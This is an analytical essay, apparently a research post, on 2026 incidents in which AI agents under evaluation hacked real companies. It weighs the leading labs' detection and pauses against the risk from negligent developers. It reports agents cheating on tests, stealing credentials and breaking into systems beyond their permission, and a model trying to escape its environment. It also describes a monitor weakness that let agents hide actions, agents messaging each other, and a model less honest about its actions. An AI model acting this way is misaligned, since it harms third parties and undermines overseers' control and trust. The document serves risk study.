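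OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Within OpenAI, they read 956 secrets stored on internal systems, including login details for one of the company's security monitoring tools.

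None of this improved the agents' test results. Most had already found the right answer by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face because they had read online that the marking also covered how a solver got the answer, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't check that.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found:

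- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the invented target of an exercise. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
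- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Anthropic's contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it later admitted that its models had also reasoned in a self-serving way and acted recklessly. In August the UK's AISI reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in in September.

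Meta and Google had similar accidents in tests that Irregular ran. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its case in early August, and that Irregular described the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* covers Google's case but doesn't identify the victims at either company. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the fix was simple and took less than a day.

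One contractor's mistake therefore affected four companies, and the formula does not include shared causes like this. If h were 0.02 for each of the three leaders and they failed independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 6 per cent. If a fault at a common supplier made all three fail together or not at all, the chance would be 2 per cent, but three leading companies failing at once would leave fewer people able to help.

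The known victims were companies that lost credentials, code or data, and none of these accounts describes injuries. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, the incidents probably count as deviations. They were not isolated. In its continuing review, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

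### Detection, disclosure and pauses

Defenders of the leading companies usually say that the companies found the problem, told the public and stopped work until they had fixed it. A careless developer might have done none of these things.

Two leading companies did stop some training over the incidents, first OpenAI and then Anthropic (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also stopped its outside hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

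| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| July and August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| August | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |

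The April freeze came before anyone knew about the break-ins. Anthropic's staff had been producing training environments faster than they could check them, and during the freeze they found problems in over 10 per cent, some of which rewarded cheating. To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of these environments. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment and attack other companies, while Anthropic's released models behaved much better. So the quality control seems to have been worth the delay, and a company that skips it could end up with a considerably worse model.

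Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is also good evidence of care, because OpenAI gave up a finished product. According to Zvi, quoting The Wall Street Journal, the model was less honest in tests than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI still hopes to build later models on the same base.

The claim that the leaders detected the problem themselves is weaker. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and getting online. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they decided the test could continue. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, another alert led OpenAI to discover its part in the break-in, and it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

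Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and published them within a week. But Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the review began only after OpenAI's announcement. He saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incident. The two victims that Anthropic had been able to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

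The disclosures were better than nothing but incomplete. OpenAI published a long technical report and invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but it asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excluded the warnings in May and June. In a separate review, the same two organisations found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weakness, but the reviewers haven't verified the fix. Casar complained that Anthropic wouldn't release its logs. Without them, outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents.

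So the defence is partly right. These companies had monitoring that eventually worked, and they gave up some time and one product. But they were slow to understand what they were seeing, and Anthropic looked only because a competitor had an accident.

### Do the leaders outweigh the tail?

The strongest reason to put the leaders first is that they face each new danger before anyone knows how to handle it, and their own safety tests may miss it. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has more information than any outsider, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reports.

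Order also matters, because if a leader's model causes a catastrophe big enough to end the contest, the careless tail can't cause one later. Suppose, with deliberately extreme numbers, that each of the three leaders had a 30 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoided it would be 0.7³, or 34 per cent, so about two thirds of the tail's contribution to the risk would disappear. Somebody who thinks loss of control is likely with the first very powerful system should therefore worry mostly about the leaders, and less about what happens at a negligent company six months later.

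Lahav, by contrast, thinks it almost impossible that humanity will die out this decade, Bloomberg reports. His company caused several of the accidents, so he has an interest in playing them down, but the accidents don't refute him. They show that current agents can break into companies without anyone telling them to, not that people would be unable to stop a more ambitious system.

The number of known incidents is also a poor guide to who is most dangerous. Suppose a careful company finds nine in ten of its own incidents and a careless one finds one in ten. If each has ten incidents, the careful company reports nine and the careless one knows about only one, which it might not report. Claude's victims hadn't noticed anything wrong, so a negligent developer's agents could have done the same to other companies without anybody knowing. And a company that never tests its model's hacking ability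 can't have an accident during a hacking test, but that doesn't show its model is safe.

Meta is one of the four companies with a known accident, but the AI Safety Index gave it a D+, so it isn't clearly a careful leader. Its accident could just as easily be evidence about negligent developers.

The table makes it possible to say what someone who puts the leaders first has to believe. Three leaders with a q of 1 amount to three holders of a dangerous capability, and eight negligent developers with a q of 0.5 amount to four. For the leaders to contribute more, their h has to be at least a third higher than that of the negligent developers:

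0.04 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.013, compared with 0.01

So a careful company would have to be more likely to cause a catastrophe than a negligent one with the same capability. This is hard to believe for misuse, because the careful company at least runs filters and can ban people, while several of the negligent ones release their weights publicly. It is quite plausible for loss of control, because the leader has the capability when it is new, runs far more agents, and uses them to build the next model. It is reasonable to think that the leaders account for most of the loss-of-control risk today, and that negligent developers account for more of the misuse risk.

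On balance, negligent developers contribute most to catastrophic risk, mainly because they will soon face the leaders' problem too. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had security staff, monitoring and outside advisers, and it still took about two months to understand what its agents were doing. xAI and DeepSeek appear to do much less safety work. If their agents started leaving each other messages, it isn't clear who would notice or who would have the authority to switch them off.
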